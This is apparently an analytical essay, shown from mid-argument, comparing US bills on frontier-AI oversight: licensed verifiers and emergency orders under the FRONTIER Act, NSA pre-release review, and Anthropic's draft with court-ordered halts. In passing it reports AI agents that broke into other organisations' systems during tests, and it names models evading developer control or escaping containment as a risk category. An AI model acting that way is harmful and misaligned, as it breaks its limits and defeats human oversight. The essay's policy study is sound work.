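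A company that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years must publish a safety framework. Every year it must hire an outside auditor to check whether it follows the framework. If its revenue over those years exceeds $5 billion and its spending reaches $10 billion, it must also retain an independent verification organisation, which judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

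The Commerce Department would license these verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. The developer would choose a licensed verifier and would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. METR gets these at Anthropic only by invitation. The verifier would send its report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not edit the government's copy.

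King traces the idea to 2023, when the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed that governments set goals for AI safety and let licensed private regulators compete to meet them. He expects competition to reward verifiers with a good record, but it could also reward lenient ones, since the companies they review are their customers. To counter this, the bill revokes a verifier's licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. Verifiers are immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, so the risk of losing their licence is their main incentive to be strict.

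Under the definition the verifier applies, safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On a strict reading, a hypothetical model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. A verifier who thought a 1% chance of such a disaster intolerable would struggle to find the safeguards inadequate under this definition.

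In the pathogen example, the verifier must also decide whether the risk is imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". If the risk is not imminent but invalidates an earlier favourable report, the verifier must report it within seven days, and the company has another seven days to say what it will do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, and the company sends both documents to the department. The bill does not require the company to follow the recommendations, though the department's licensing rules might make some corrections compulsory. If the risk is imminent, the verifier must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours "for consideration of an emergency order". With two weeks until release, the Secretary would have at least 11 days to act.

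### What the Secretary may do

Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order can apply to particular users or uses, so officials could, for example, block the model's answers on pathogens and leave the rest available. Each order starts as provisional, which requires only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent.

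| Time | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Within 72 hours of the verifier's determination | The verifier refers the risk to the Secretary |
| Day 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| By day 10 | The developer may ask for a hearing in the department |
| Within 30 days of that request | The Secretary must decide, and has the burden of showing adequate evidence |
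| By day 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

Under the bill, a final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. Every emergency order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The bill would therefore have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June, when the government's letter about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models did not describe the danger specifically.

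A company that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The smallest company that must hire a verifier has revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum penalty is roughly twice its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it is about 7% of daily revenue. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order also risks up to ten years in prison, which executives may fear more than the fine.

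The bill does not require the Secretary to answer a referral. He "may" issue an order, and if he does nothing, he need not give reasons to the verifier, the public or Congress. Congress receives copies of orders but not of referrals. The developer, by contrast, must respond to the verifier, on penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill provides one partial check by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and referrals, so officials outside the administration may learn of the danger. The attorneys general can sue a developer that breaks the bill's rules, but releasing a dangerous model breaks those rules only if the developer also violates its own framework.

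### An office that exists in a definition

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers, write the rules and read the reports. Critics complain that the bill barely creates this office. It appears in the list of definitions, in a sentence that lets the Commerce Secretary appoint someone to the post. The Senate would not vote on the appointment, although it confirms the department's other under secretaries. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts. The fees the office collects may cover only the cost of registering developers. The new official would still have to write three sets of rules, after public comment, within 180 days of enactment.

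King argues that the US center could be useful without running the scheme, by supplying test methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. He wants Congress to invest heavily in it. The verifiers would also bring much of the technical expertise, so the office could be smaller than a body that tests models itself. Congress could amend the bill or fund the office in an annual spending law. These replies are reasonable, but the office would still need experts because it must find "every element" of a verifier's plan adequate before granting a licence.

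An underfunded office could also delay the scheme. The largest developers must hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on the work, but the bill sets no deadline for granting that licence. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the Secretary could still issue emergency orders on other evidence, but he would not receive the verifier referrals that the bill provides for.

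The thresholds may also leave gaps. King points out that a research company could spend more than $10 billion before it earned much revenue, and so escape verification. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but cannot lower it, even if developers find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

### Why a private verifier cannot give the order

Congress could shorten the path from finding to order by letting the verifier itself stop the release. The Supreme Court's private non-delegation doctrine makes this difficult because it limits how far the government can hand its powers to private parties.

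The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). It concerned a 1935 law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including companies that had not agreed. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the law gave private people power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own. Congress replaced the law with one under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission kept control.

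*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same distinction to telephone subsidies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms companies pay into a fund for affordable service, and a private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need. The Court upheld the system six to three because the company only advises and the FCC decides. It did so even though the FCC's rules treat the charge as approved if the commissioners take no action within 14 days. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result, doubted that the private non-delegation doctrine has an independent basis in the Constitution.

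Under these cases, a verifier can inspect a developer, judge its safeguards and report its findings to the government, but an official must issue any order that binds the company. The FRONTIER Act follows this division. If the department's rules forced developers to adopt whatever corrections a verifier prescribed, with no appeal to an official, a company could cite *Carter Coal* to challenge those rules.

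Congress may be able to go further than the bill does, for example by pausing a release for ten days after a finding of imminent risk unless the Secretary lifts the pause. The 14-day rule in the FCC case gives that idea some support, but stopping a company's product is a much heavier use of government power than estimating a budget. Lower courts have also disagreed about private enforcement under a 2020 horse racing law, which lets a private authority investigate and punish violations under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. One federal appeals court upheld the law in 2023, and another rejected the authority's enforcement powers in 2024. In 2025, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider after the FCC decision.

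The doctrine requires an official to make the decision, but Congress can still require that official to decide by a deadline and give reasons, so the doctrine does not explain why the Secretary may stay silent. The Transportation Secretary already has to do this for the NTSB's recommendations, and that duty is not generally thought to delegate government power to the Board.

### Thirty days at the NSA

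A government agency would do the testing under the American AI Security Act, so the private delegation problem does not arise. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and supply details of its training, safety tests and release plans before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version.

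The NSA would have 30 days to check a model for abilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could extend the review once, by 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. In the pathogen example, the developer would miss its release date unless the review ended in time. If the NSA recommended stronger safeguards, the developer would generally have to add them before release. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which lets the developer go ahead unless the Secretary acts, this bill would make it wait for the review.

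Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. King thinks private verifiers could attract former company engineers and other specialists. Gottheimer's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because the NSA knows what foreign intelligence services can do. It is weaker for pathogens, because the agency mainly specializes in communications and computer networks and would probably need biologists from elsewhere.

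The review would also come too late for some dangers. It begins only as release approaches, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The FRONTIER Act also covers development and internal use.

If the government does not finish the required review in time, the developer may release the model. US merger law works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can complete the deal unless officials have asked for more information. Companies often withdraw their notice and file it again to give officials another 30 days, because they may otherwise face a long investigation. An AI developer might do the same if it expected the NSA to find a problem, although each month of delay would hurt it more than it hurts most merging companies, because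 models become outdated quickly.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge

Anthropic's representatives circulated their draft bill privately in Congress before Politico reported on it on 16 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a risk found partway through a long assessment could be reported sooner.

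The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and exceed the threshold in California's law ($1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured). It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The pathogen finding could qualify if the department persuaded the judge that the risk was imminent.

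Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes objections from two critics who read the draft. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would owe its view no deference. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm from letting the model continue. Calvin thought this could make a court order harder to get than it is now.

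Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought registration without licensing would lead evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least demanding review. He praised the provisions that keep evaluators working continuously and give them better access to information, though he thought the access rules might conflict with constitutional limits on searches. He also accepted the argument for weak emergency powers that a President who disliked a particular company could abuse strong ones. Anthropic had been through the June suspension a few months earlier.

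Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a statement included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He compared the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers and agreed that the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would require companies to report a model that breaks out of containment and reaches outside systems. Anthropic was also looking for ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

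Cimino wrote that the draft does not replace the export controls that the government used in June, but Reuters reported that the draft bars every other department and official from suspending a model. An export licence requirement can have the effect of a suspension, as it did for Anthropic, so there is some doubt about whether the government could still use those controls.

### If officials are slow, unwilling or wrong

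| Problem | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials are slow | The developer releases the model | The developer waits up to 60 days, then may release it | The developer releases the model |
| Officials are unwilling | The Secretary can ignore the referral without giving reasons | The NSA can recommend nothing or let the deadline pass | The department can decline to go to court |
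| Officials block a safe model | The order can last up to 45 days before ordinary court review | The developer must follow the recommendations or challenge them | A judge must agree before any halt |
| Officials clear a dangerous model | The verifier keeps monitoring and can refer it again | The next review comes only with a substantially modified version | The evaluator can report again |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and he cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the provisional order's 45 days ran out while officials were still writing their finding, the developer could release the pathogen model, and the Secretary would need materially different facts to stop it again. If a developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has only five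 days left to issue the final order.

A longer deadline would help with this, but none of the three proposals deals well with an official who does not want to act. The workplace safety law that Cimino mentioned, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, handles this better. Under section 13, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must tell the workers and the employer that he is recommending court action. If the labor secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, a worker at risk can ask a court to make him do so. The FRONTIER Act could do the same by requiring notice of a referral to Congress and letting someone, perhaps the verifier or a state attorney general, sue over an arbitrary refusal.

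The opposite risk is an unjustified order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department that issues a provisional order also holds the hearing on it. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the order until the Secretary makes a final one, and a judge may then overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before a court could consider whether the evidence supported it.

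Mowshowitz still prefers to stop the model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier models may be irreversible. This seems right for a model with downloadable weights or a pathogen weakness like the one in the example. It is less convincing for a disputed flaw in a model that hospitals and security teams already use, where a narrow restriction may be enough.

The FRONTIER Act tries to limit political misuse. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could immediately sue over any other action taken for that reason. Officials could still give a different reason. In his June letter, Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain Anthropic's models, and a similar letter might fall outside the rule.

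The NSA's recommendations would also be difficult to challenge. A developer could probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but judges usually defer to classified national security assessments, and the lawsuit would probably outlast the review. Only Anthropic's draft would require officials to go through a judge to get an order. This protects developers best from a mistaken or hostile official, but it makes a justified halt slower and less certain.

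### State laws and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says the provision targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law, SB 315. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

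This provision has no start date, so it would presumably take effect when the President signed the bill. The federal reporting system could take another 180 days, and the largest developers might not need a verifier for well over a year, so developers could be free of California's duties before the federal ones began. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill also has no clause saying what happens if a court strikes down the federal disclosure rules, so the ban on state rules might survive alone. A court could instead decide that Congress would not have wanted the ban without the disclosure rules, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle the matter.

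Anthropic's draft would restrict states more. According to Calvin, it appears to bar them from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their residents from imminent catastrophe. Eight states were already asking a court to halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow such a case under general consumer law, because it overrides only three kinds of state rules. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state law without a sufficiently strong federal law. Cimino promised to revise the draft to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that does not limit regulation.

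In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different kind of bill, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering limits on state laws and a role for the federal courts in blocking models. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

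Like the bills to codify the US center, these will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so either party can usually block them. Trump can veto any that pass. In mid-September he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, which left open the possibility of putting its controls into law. A law that went no further than the accord would still not give officials the power to stop a model.

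Gottheimer, quoted in MeriTalk, hopes the next House will pass a bill the Senate can accept, starting with national security and critical infrastructure. Bullock expects new bills that would embed auditors in the companies, and he thinks they will be more ambitious than Anthropic's draft. Mowshowitz opposed any deal on state laws in the last weeks of the old Congress because he expected better terms from the new one. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins, so members of Congress will have to decide whether to override a reporting system that has already started.
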